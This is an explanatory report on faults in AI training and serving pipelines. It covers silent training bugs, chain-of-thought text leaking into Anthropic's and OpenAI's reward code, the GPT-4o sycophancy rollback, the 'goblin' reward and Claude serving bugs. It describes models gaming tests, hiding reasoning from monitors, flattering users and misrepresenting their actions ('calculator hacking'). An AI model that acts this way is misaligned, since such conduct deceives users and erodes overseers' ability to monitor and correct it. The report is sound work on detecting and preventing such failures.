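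The team measured false alarms on 63 programs without known bugs. The rate was under 2% when the rules came from five or six example programs, and under 5% when they came from two or three. Real investigations can produce a higher share of false alarms. For one newly found bug, TrainCheck reported 100 violations, of which 52 were genuine. The others included violations of a rule that a certain setting must be 0.5, which was true of the example program but irrelevant to the user's. Checking 100 rules usually slowed training by less than 2%, though some toy programs took up to 1.6 times as long.

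TrainCheck would probably have missed the accumulation bug. It stores a short fingerprint of each tensor (a block of numbers) instead of the numbers themselves, so it can detect that two sets of weights differ but not that a loss is 1.50 when it should be 1.10. It also can't inspect code written in languages other than Python. A deeper problem is deciding which runs are healthy enough to learn rules from. Before October 2024, Hugging Face's example programs would have seemed a good source, but they had the bug when accumulation was on. Wen and colleagues similarly object that rules learned from training code can miss faults in that code, so they take their references from the model's official release where they can.

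Few developers seem to check such rules yet. In their March 2026 talk *Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, Jiang and Huang said that current practice still relies on coarse, noisy signals sampled occasionally.

### Good scores from faulty runs

Tests of the finished model can catch problems that no check of the code will, including a reward that the developers chose badly. They also come closest to measuring what users care about. But they compare a model with other models or with a target, not with the model that a correct run would have produced. If a fault lowers a model's score by two points and the model still beats its predecessor by three, the developers will probably be pleased with the result and not suspect a fault.

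Small losses are also hard to measure. When a model answers about 70% of 500 questions correctly, the standard error of its score is about two percentage points. Even if the developers had a correctly trained model to compare it with, they would need nearly 17,000 questions for each model to bring the standard error of the difference down to half a point, assuming they draw the two sets of questions independently.

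Wen and colleagues checked five models on three open-source training frameworks and found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. At least 16 of the silent ones were in runs that had passed whole-run checks, which test whether a run follows its recipe and trains stably. In one case, the software loaded OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b with the rows and columns of some weight matrices swapped. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, then fell steadily, and the run passed. Any decent test of the finished model would very likely have caught this error.

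Another problem is harder to detect from outside. The program stored weights at such low precision that small updates were lost to rounding, and 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed in a step stayed the same. The loss still looked normal. If a company fine-tuned a good model this way, the result could score well because the original model was good, even though the training had taught it little.

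The loss can't separate faults from harmless changes either. *ATTUNE* (2026), which describes a system for speeding up training, tests a safety gate that compares settings and checks the loss at the start of a run. The gate passed all 460 legitimate runs and rejected 34 faulty ones, but it missed nine other faults. One of these was a one-token shift in the mask that marks which tokens count in training. It moved the loss by only 2.0%, about as much as the largest legitimate change, so a stricter limit would have started to reject good runs.

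In the BLOOM case, even a good test run on the training machines could have missed the damage, because the harm came when someone merged the drifting copies into one model. When Jiang and colleagues recreated the bug in a small model, merging raised the loss on test data by 2.74% after 2,000 iterations and by 4.67% after 4,000.

### When the hardware is wrong

Sometimes a chip gets the arithmetic wrong even though the code is correct, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to it during a 54-day stretch of Llama 3 training, and Google estimated that it affected Gemini's training every week or two. Qualifying the software wouldn't prevent these faults, though a check that runs during training might catch them.

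Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they gave wrong results. The team paired each with a healthy machine, trained the same model on both, and controlled the order of operations so that any difference had to come from the hardware. Some individual values were wrong by a factor of hundreds or more, but the effect on a whole update was small. On the worst machine, the error reached 5.1% of the size of the true gradient.

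Over longer pretraining runs, the loss stayed about the same on faulty and healthy machines, but the weights drifted apart. These runs were clearly wrong by an equivalence test, even though their loss was fine. Fine-tuning on most of the faulty machines also gave models of similar quality. On a few, the loss spiked, and in some cases this ruined the weights completely.

### Whether small faults matter

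A developer could take these results as a reason not to worry, because training is noisy anyway and later updates can correct a small mistake. Unsloth measured how far the weights of a small fine-tuned add-on ended up from those produced by full-batch training. The distance was between 0.0196 and 0.0286 with the faulty accumulation, compared with 0.0068 from rounding alone. Unsloth didn't report that the resulting models were worse at their tasks. If every discrepancy counts as an error, engineers may spend weeks tracking down faults that no user would notice.

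The effects of some faults fade as training continues. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time in 1% of the training steps of two small models, each with fewer than 140 million weights. They compared the loss with that of clean runs at its worst point and at the end of training. Corruption in several parts of the model caused a large jump in the loss that mostly went away.

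By contrast, faults in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine how much each token influences the others, barely changed the loss at first but left the largest deviations at the end of training. Xia and colleagues think the attention calculation hides the size of the error, while the wrong pattern of attention continues to affect later updates. So a developer can't use the immediate effect on the loss to decide which faults to ignore. However, the models were tiny, the faults were artificial, and a higher loss doesn't necessarily mean a user would notice a change in behaviour.

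There is less reason to expect training to recover from software bugs than from random hardware faults. Random errors may push the weights in different directions over time, but the accumulation bug favoured tokens in short micro-batches at every update, so more training wouldn't average it out. The BLOOM bug also did more damage the longer it ran.

Checking everything for hardware faults seems to slow training only modestly. Xia and colleagues compute the queries and keys twice and add lighter checks elsewhere, which slows training by 1.65% to 6.76%. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao repeat the latest training step when an update looks suspicious, and in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) they found this effective in models of up to 1.3 billion weights. The developer doesn't have to know whether the fault would have mattered. Repeating a step doesn't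 help with a software bug, because the same code will make the same mistake. The developer has to fix the code and then decide whether to restart an expensive run or keep a model that may be slightly worse, usually without knowing how much worse it is.

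## Reasoning text that reached the reward code at Anthropic and OpenAI

A developer who can't know the correct weights for a model can still decide which data each program may read. Anthropic and OpenAI both try to keep the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, out of their reward pipelines. In 2026 both companies disclosed that some of this text had reached those pipelines anyway.

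Developers read reasoning text for signs that a model is doing something it shouldn't. Suppose a model can't fix a program and writes that it will copy the expected answers into the code to pass the tests. If a grader receives that sentence and lowers the score, training may teach the model to stop cheating, or only to stop mentioning it. In the second case, the text looks better but is less useful as evidence. A grader that receives only the finished program can't reward or punish the reasoning directly.

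### Errors in Claude's training

In December 2025, before these errors came to light, Anthropic added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the document that reports the model's tests. The paragraph clarified that Anthropic had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025).

Four months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed a technical error in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model. In about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, the reward code could read the chain of thought. An episode is one attempt at a task, and tasks are grouped into environments, each with its own scoring code. The faulty environments covered operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of problems in science, engineering and mathematics. The error also affected the training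 of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic describes where the error occurred but not what caused it or how anyone noticed it, and the company removed some text from the public version. Anthropic writes that it found errors, presumably including this one, in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing the model. It doesn't think these errors pose significant safety risks at this level of capability, but says they "reflect a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

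Anthropic already had two checks on its environments. Before training, it screened them for ways to earn reward by cheating and for mismatches between the instructions and the reward. During training, it monitored the episodes for bad behaviour. In a test on realistic examples of cheating, a key part of this monitoring flagged about 90% of them often enough to count as a severe problem. But as Anthropic describes them, both checks covered what the model did or what the reward encouraged, not which data the reward code received, so reasoning text could leak into that code without triggering either check.

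*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes two earlier leaks. In one, a separate error in the training of Opus 4.6 exposed reasoning text in fewer than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. Anthropic reported that leak in the model's system card but missed the apparently far larger error in the same model that it disclosed in April. In the other, graders received the reasoning text of Claude Opus 4, seemingly because Anthropic hadn't decided whether it wanted to prevent this. That case was closer to a specification error than to a bug, because there was no clearly stated rule for the code to break.

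More models had the problem. A reader commenting on a forum copy of *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* gives the share for Claude Opus 4.7 as 7.8% of episodes. In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 disclosed that technical errors had again led to accidental supervision of the chain of thought, in roughly 0.1% of episodes. Some of that training may have happened before the April disclosure, so the figure doesn't show that a repair failed. The matching part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, mentions no such error, though that doesn't prove there was none.

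### The error at OpenAI

In its post on Anthropic, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping reasoning text out of its training rewards. OpenAI then disclosed that reasoning text had also reached its own rewards, which Redwood Research discussed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI used language models to score each attempt from a record of it, and for some recent models that record included the chain of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts.

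OpenAI found the leak by building a system that automatically detects this kind of training and running it on past training runs. Outsiders had seen no sign of the leak in the finished models' reasoning text. Redwood's praise was based partly on how openly OpenAI's models described their own misbehaviour, with examples from the older model o3. That openness was weak evidence of whether OpenAI had followed its rule on later models.

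### Reading a sample of reward inputs

Redwood Research proposes two checks that Anthropic could have used. The simpler one is for a person to read the exact input to the reward code or reward model in 100 random episodes. If a fraction p of episodes has the fault, the chance that n random episodes include none of them is (1 − p)^n. For the 8% leak this is 0.92^100, or about 0.02%, and the average sample would contain eight faulty episodes. Smaller leaks are much harder to find this way:

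| Share of episodes | Example | Chance that 100 random episodes include none | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Claude Mythos Preview | 0.02% | 36 |
| 1.5% | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 22% | 199 |
| 0.1% | Claude Opus 4.8 | 90% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | the smaller leak in Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% | about 30,000 |

The check also requires an inspector who knows that reasoning text shouldn't be there. But with an 8% leak, even an inspector who overlooked half of the faulty inputs would miss the leak in only 1.7% of audits.

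Choosing episodes more carefully can make small leaks easier to find. Redwood suggests reading some episodes from stages of training that have an unusual influence on the model, such as the end. If all the affected episodes in the smaller Opus 4.6 leak fell in the last 1% of training, they would make up about 1% of the episodes in that stage, and a sample of 100 from it would miss them 37% of the time instead of 99%. Anthropic's larger leak was confined to particular environments, so a team could also read a few inputs from every environment. This would catch a fault that affected every episode in one environment, however rarely training used that environment.

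Redwood acknowledges that a team may not have a representative set of environments to sample before its first full training run. But an audit of the training of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 could still have come in time to protect Mythos Preview.

### Changing the text and recomputing the reward

In the second check, a program changes only the chain of thought in a finished episode and recomputes the reward, so no human has to read the episode. If the reward code can't read the chain of thought, the change can't affect the reward. This is an equivalence test, like comparing full-batch training with gradient accumulation.

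When the grader is a language model, its score can vary even on identical input. The program must therefore also score unchanged episodes repeatedly and check whether changing the text moves the score more than repetition does. It would find a large effect quickly but could take a long time to find a small one. In its review of the OpenAI incident, Redwood Research imagines a grader that mostly ignores the reasoning but shifts its score by one point out of ten in 1% of cases. If all the shifts were in the same direction, the average score would move by 0.01 points. With random variation of about one point in each score, the program would need around 80,000 pairs of scores before that difference reached two standard errors.

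Testing whether the text reaches the grader at all is easier. The team could put a unique random string into the chain of thought and search for it in whatever the grader receives. One episode would be enough to expose a leak that affected every episode in an environment, even if the grader's score didn't change. The search would miss the leak if other code summarised the reasoning before passing it on. Changing the text might still change the score in that case, so it makes sense to run both tests. A reader commenting on *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* also suggests integration tests, which run automatically on the assembled software before release. Better still, shared code could delete the reasoning field before any environment's reward code received the episode.

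Redwood Research estimates that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours, and that a process to catch faulty environments fairly reliably before training would take a couple of person-weeks. These are an outsider's guesses, and Redwood says it is speculating wildly about what happened inside Anthropic. It supposes that many groups were writing environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for making sure they all followed the rule. The tests are simple, but adding them to a large company's training software could take longer than an outsider would expect.

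### How much the leaks mattered

The 8% is an upper limit on the share of episodes in which Anthropic's error could have let reasoning change the reward, and nobody outside the company knows the real share. One reader of Redwood's post argued that the leak should have had no effect, because the reward in computer use or office work depends on whether the model completed the task. That holds when the scorer is a short program that checks the contents of a file, but Anthropic writes that preference models, a kind of reward model, also received the text in some cases. Another reader replied that such a model may have instructions to judge general conduct, and that even one judging only task completion might give a lower score for a stated plan to cheat.

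Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the leak significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. In one test it replaced the model's reasoning text with a paraphrase, and the model solved mathematics problems just as well, which suggests the model wasn't using the text as a private code. The test doesn't show whether the model had learned to leave things out of its reasoning text. Anthropic's safety argument doesn't rely heavily on reasoning text, because the company considers it an unreliable way to detect whether a model is attempting something harmful.

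Comparing successive models gives only weak evidence about the leak's effects. The reader who supplied the figure for Opus 4.7 noted that the leak was far smaller in Opus 4.8, yet the change had no significant effect on tests of how well reasoning text reveals a model's conduct. But the two models differ in many other ways, and learned behavior can pass from one model to the next. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview partly on transcripts from earlier models, so a leak in one model's training could influence later models even after the code is fixed.

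OpenAI did more to measure the consequences and concluded that substantial effects were unlikely. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI compared graders with and without access to the reasoning text and found no easily measured difference in their scores. Its measure of how well people can monitor a model through its reasoning also stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on this measure, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also ran experiments to test how much grading of reasoning text it takes to change that text. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any released model, and the amounts of training OpenAI tried didn't change the properties it examined.

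Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, writing that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern about deploying the affected models. The remaining concern is that the measurements may not have been sensitive enough. Graders that saw the reasoning text disagreed with graders that didn't about as often as two graders without it disagreed when given slightly different instructions. If two such graders disagree 3% of the time, which the reviewer thinks is plausible, the comparison could easily miss a 1% effect. The reviewer guesses that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens. A 1% effect on 1.5% of those would still cover 1.5 billion tokens.

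An overall measure might also miss a change in something rare. The reviewer imagines that the model mentioned goals it shouldn't have in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and that the grader lowered the score only for those. That would be 0.0015% of all attempts, or 15 in a million. The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently because of a multiplication error, which makes its case look somewhat stronger than it is. Training might then remove just those remarks without changing the overall measure. The reviewer put the chance that the leak had suppressed concerning statements of this sort at perhaps 3%. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons.

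Redwood argues that Anthropic's processes are inadequate even if no harm is proven. It says Anthropic should have reworked its procedures after the first leak in Opus 4.6, and that the repetition shows they aren't reliable enough for the rate of progress the company expects. Redwood thinks such errors will become more likely and more dangerous as companies hand more development work to AI.

In the same post, Redwood Research says it doesn't take the leaks as representative of Anthropic's safety work, since protecting reasoning text was not a top priority at the company. It thanks Anthropic for reporting the leaks, and one of its researchers suspects that other parts of Anthropic's training do more than these accidents to discourage Claude from writing out its reasoning. The later review of OpenAI's incident warns companies and activists against focusing too much on this one rule, because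 training on answers alone can also change how a model reasons in writing.

### Testing the model and testing the data flow

These concessions make the leaks less alarming, but they do little to show that testing the finished model is enough. Anthropic and OpenAI tested the affected models extensively and released them, and Anthropic still can't say whether the leak changed how its model reasons. Finding out directly would mean training the same model again without the fault and comparing the two, which is very expensive at this scale. The leak may also have made the model's reasoning text less reliable for checking the model, much as a compiler defect can make tests of the compiler's output unreliable.

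Under ISO 26262, the reward code would probably rate TCL3, because no later step was likely to catch this error. Confidence from use would have failed here, as it would have for gradient accumulation. Validation would have had a good chance of finding the leak, because the team would have had to write down that the reward must not depend on the chain of thought and then test the code against that requirement. Writing down the requirement would also have cleared up the confusion over Opus 4.

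However, the validation would have had to cover every environment, including new ones as teams added them. Qualification documents describe the software as it was when it was tested, so an automatic test that blocks any new environment with a leak would probably give more protection. The company would also have to keep the results. If a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, relied on a model's reasoning text, it would need test results from the training run that produced that model, because a general policy against training on the chain of thought did not prevent the leaks at Anthropic.

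## The GPT-4o sycophancy update: a reward that worked as coded

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of releasing it because the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI published two accounts of the problem, and neither mentions faulty code. As far as outsiders can tell, the reward pipeline computed what its designers had specified.

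The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. Late that night, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's message. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. That week, OpenAI's short post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback. On 2 May, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account of the training and the review.

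OpenAI writes that the new model, as well as flattering users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. *Lecture 9* of Lambert's course on training with human feedback gives the example of a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, which the model called "incredibly powerful".

### A change in the balance of rewards

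OpenAI combines several reward signals during reinforcement learning, such as whether an answer is correct, safe, liked by users, and consistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not say how the signals were weighted.

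Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user feedback has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the honest answer leads by

0.2(1 − w) − 0.5w = 0.2 − 0.7w

The honest answer scores higher as long as w is below about 0.29. At a weight of 0.15, it leads by 0.095. If another team adds a second signal with the same bias, also at 0.15, the combined weight is 0.30 and the flattering answer scores 0.01 higher. Either addition would have looked fine alone. A similar effect could explain why each of OpenAI's changes had seemed beneficial when tested separately.

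Reinforcement learning can turn a small advantage like this into a strong habit. Lambert's intuition is that it always improves whichever objective is easiest to improve. The problem doesn't show up in the reward curve. Lambert describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers used a large reward model in place of human preferences and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. When they trained a language model against one of the smaller models, its score from the smaller model kept rising, while its score from the large model peaked and then fell.

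### The checks before launch

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run on fixed sets of test questions, covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI also checked answers to high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide.

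OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new model and comparing their reactions with other users'. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that the winning version was known internally as HH. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

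OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The test and the new reward therefore shared a weakness, since both treated users' approval as evidence of quality. Slotosch and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which a team compiles its product and its tests with the same faulty compiler. Testing with more users would have measured approval more precisely, but it would not have shown whether the model's responses were good.

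The last check was hands-on testing by staff who know the Model Spec well. OpenAI writes that some of them thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that no tester explicitly flagged sycophancy and some were more worried about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a more specific warning. Their sources say the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts are compatible if that discussion took place outside the formal tests, but the newspaper's account makes the launch harder to excuse.

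OpenAI had to choose between good metrics and the subjective judgement of a few experts. It launched the update because users in the A/B test had liked the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollback didn't fully solve the problem either. It restored a version from March, which OpenAI kept for its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had said that the last couple of updates made the model too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count the March version among those updates. A test that compared HH only with its predecessor would therefore have understated how sycophantic HH was.

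Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It promised to treat hallucination, deception and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also planned an early test phase for volunteers and said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback. Its published list of process changes does not include reviewing new reward signals before training starts.

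### Two kinds of error

Code with an implementation error does something its developers didn't intend, while code with a specification error does what they intended, but the intention was wrong or incomplete. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the developers would have spotted the error by reading the code before training a model. OpenAI's researchers would have corrected the reversed reward sign of 2019 on sight. The designers of the GPT-4o reward would presumably have approved every line and changed their minds only after seeing what the model had learned.

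If the published accounts are complete, a perfectly qualified training stack would have produced the same sycophantic model, so critics can reasonably say that tool assurance addresses the lesser problem. OpenAI's 2016 post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* had already described badly specified rewards as a way for reinforcement learning to fail. The consequences can also be serious. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died. However, those cases span far more than the few days the HH update was in use, and nobody has traced them to a single reward signal.

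Whether the sycophancy was an implementation error depends on which document counts as the specification. The code matched the reward design. But the reward was OpenAI's attempt to put the Model Spec into practice, and the Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, so by that standard the reward was itself a faulty implementation. In his blog entry *2nd May 2025*, the programmer Willison (2025) compares OpenAI's longer account to a good outage report, except that the incident was a "personality bug".

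Whether the April reward pipeline passes qualification depends on what its requirements document says. The pipeline passes if it is only required to add up certain signals with certain weights, but it fails if the requirement is that an answer must not get a higher reward for flattering the user.

### Requirements for a reward

Aviation handles wrong requirements at the level of the whole aircraft system. In a hazard analysis, engineers list the ways the system could cause harm, including when every part works as designed. They write requirements to prevent that harm, then validate them by checking that they are correct and complete. (Validating a tool under ISO 26262 is a different task, which takes the requirements as given.) *ARP4754B Explained*, a guide from Jama Software, which sells requirements-management software, describes the industry guideline for this stage.

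For a reward, the team would ask what unwanted behaviour could also score well on each signal. Flattery is an obvious answer for thumbs-up ratings. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of Anthropic's preference data, in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Anthropic had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time.

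The team could then require that agreeing with a user's mistake not raise the total reward. To test this, it could write pairs of answers to the same question, one correcting the mistake and one accepting it, and score both with the proposed weights. The invented reward above would fail this test at a combined weight of 0.30, so the team would find the problem before paying for a training run.

Answers written by hand may not resemble what the model would produce. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers a basis for testing the reward on the model's own answers. It proves that sycophancy increases when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the high-reward answers that the model gives before RLHF. If 25% of a model's answers to misleading questions accept the mistake in the question, but 50% of its highest-reward answers do, the reward is likely to make the model more sycophantic.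 A team could estimate both shares from a sample, but would still need a reliable way to recognise sycophantic answers.

### Change control

Supporters of qualification can point out that the aviation standards require change control as well as tool testing. Engineers must record each change, work out what it could affect, and repeat the relevant checks. *AC 20-115D* (2017), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), covers the tool standard DO-330 along with DO-178C, and includes changes to already approved software. *AC 00-69*, a set of FAA best practices, extends the analysis of a change to any requirements, design and code it affects, even if engineers didn't modify them. The analysis must also identify the work needed to keep the software safe.

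Jama Software lists four categories for this analysis: new, modified, affected, and unmodified and unaffected. OpenAI's update might have looked like this:

| Part | Category | Question for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| User-feedback reward | New | What besides a good answer earns a thumbs-up? |
| Primary reward | Affected | What was it preventing, and does it still have enough weight to do so? |
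| Memory | Modified | Does the model agree more readily with a user it remembers? |
| Training data | Modified | Does the newer data change how the model treats users? |

The primary reward is the entry an ordinary code review would most easily miss. Perhaps nobody edited it, but its influence fell because of what others added. To find out what it had been preventing, a reviewer would have needed a sycophancy test, and the release process had none.

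The hazard was well known inside OpenAI, so an impact analysis could have covered it, even though such an analysis finds only the problems somebody thinks of and the company may have understood the role of its primary reward only in hindsight. A stronger objection is that the managers who overruled their expert testers could also have approved a superficial analysis. Change control would probably have forced OpenAI to run the missing test, but only if the launch could not go ahead without it.

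It would also take more work than filling in a form. OpenAI tests many changes separately and then combines them. Ten changes have 1,024 possible combinations, far too many to train. Leaving out one change at a time would take ten extra runs, and might still miss the cause if any two of three changes could produce the problem, because removing one would leave the other two.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a scheme for medical devices that change often. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) applies to devices that use AI. The manufacturer describes its planned modifications, how it will develop and test them, and their expected impact. The agency reviews the plan once, and the manufacturer doesn't have to make a new submission for each modification in it (Federal Register, 2024). A similar plan for ChatGPT, which had five major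 GPT-4o updates in about a year, could allow small changes to existing reward weights if the model passes set tests, but a new kind of reward would need its own review.

### A reward for mentioning goblins

A year after the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI disclosed another reward that had taught its models an unintended behaviour. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that models from GPT-5.1 onwards increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. In November 2025 OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch, but the increase didn't seem alarming. The behaviour became obvious after GPT-5.4, and the company looked for a cause.

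OpenAI had used a separate reward to train ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as other answers. OpenAI compared outputs with and without creature words on the same tasks and found that the Nerdy reward tended to favour those with creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. This comparison is much like the paired test for flattery, but OpenAI ran it after the models had picked up the habit of using these words.

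The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without that personality. OpenAI thinks later training spread the habit, especially when it reused the model's outputs as examples. A reviewer who looked only at the Nerdy personality would have missed part of the effect. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and picked up the same habit.

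Goblins are harmless, but the case shows a limit of hazard analysis, because nobody would have listed them as a hazard. Finding such surprises before release requires a broader search of the new model's behaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a method that OpenAI developed for this. OpenAI takes real conversations with an earlier model, has the new model write the next response, and searches the results for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Applied afterwards to GPT-5.1, the method revealed "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something.

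The method also estimates how common each problem will be after release, with mixed success. It predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the one real users reach. They suspect the main cause was that their tests generated responses with different software than ChatGPT uses.

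## Three faults in Claude's serving systems in August and September 2025

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain of poor or strange responses. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published on 17 September, attributes these to three separate faults in the serving stack. Anthropic denies that it ever lowers quality to cope with heavy demand.

### One model on three kinds of chip

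Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Customers use it through Anthropic's own apps and API, or through two cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Each kind of chip needs its own optimised code, so a fault can affect one kind and not the others. Anthropic says it has strict equivalence standards, meant to give users the same quality whichever chip runs the model, but the postmortem doesn't describe the tests behind them.

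InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind, who wondered whether the freedom to use three kinds of chip was worth the harm to development speed and customers. Schmid works for a competitor that designs one of the three, but the problem he describes is real, because Anthropic has to validate every change to its serving code on all three kinds.

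### Misrouted requests and stray characters

The first fault began on 5 August. Anthropic was preparing servers that could take in up to a million tokens at once, and a routing error sent some ordinary requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to them. The answers were worse, though Anthropic doesn't explain why. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers sent many more short requests to the million-token servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. It was much rarer on the cloud services, with a peak of 0.18% on Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

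About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some had many, because the routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests would probably go to the same server as the first. If the system had routed each message independently at the 0.8% rate, a user who sent 30 messages would have had a 21% chance of at least one bad answer, usually among many good ones. Sticky routing instead gave a smaller group of users repeated bad answers while everyone else saw nothing wrong, so users' reports online contradicted each other.

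Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September but didn't finish rolling it out on its own platform until 16 September, or on Bedrock until 18 September. Its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), had already listed the problem as resolved on 9 September.

The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed a wrong configuration to the TPU servers behind its own API. A performance optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and a programmer might get code with an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change. The postmortem doesn't give the share of requests affected by this fault or the third one.

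### How a compiler lost the most probable token

The third fault was in XLA, the compiler that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for TPUs. It affected the step in which the serving program chooses the next token.

After the model computes the probabilities, the program keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and discards the rest to avoid nonsense. It then picks one of the remaining tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature zero the program should always pick the most probable token.

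To apply the threshold, the program must sort the tokens by probability. Sorting them all is slow on TPUs because the tens of chips or more that share each model would have to exchange data. Anthropic therefore used an approximate top-k operation, which quickly finds the k most probable tokens but may miss a few of the less likely ones.

The trouble started with rounding. Claude computes its probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format that uses half the memory of ordinary 32-bit numbers but is less precise. PyTorch's *precision tutorial* gives 1.00390625 as an example of a number that can be stored exactly in the 32-bit format but not in bf16. Near 0.35, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.002 apart, so probabilities of 0.3500 and 0.3505 both round to 0.3496.

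The part of the TPU that does this work handles 32-bit numbers natively, so XLA may save time by carrying out some steps in 32 bits even when the programmer asked for 16. The setting that allows this is on by default, as Android's copy of XLA's source code shows.

Using more precision in one step can cause errors if a step that must agree with it uses a less precise version of the same number. In a simplified example, one step works in 32 bits and finds that the highest probability is 0.3505. The next step keeps only tokens with at least that probability, but it reads the 16-bit values. In 16 bits, the most likely token has a probability of 0.3496, so the program discards it.

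In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU code occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and added a workaround. By August 2025 its engineers had traced the problem to mixed precision. They rewrote the code that chooses tokens and deployed it on 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates). They also removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause.

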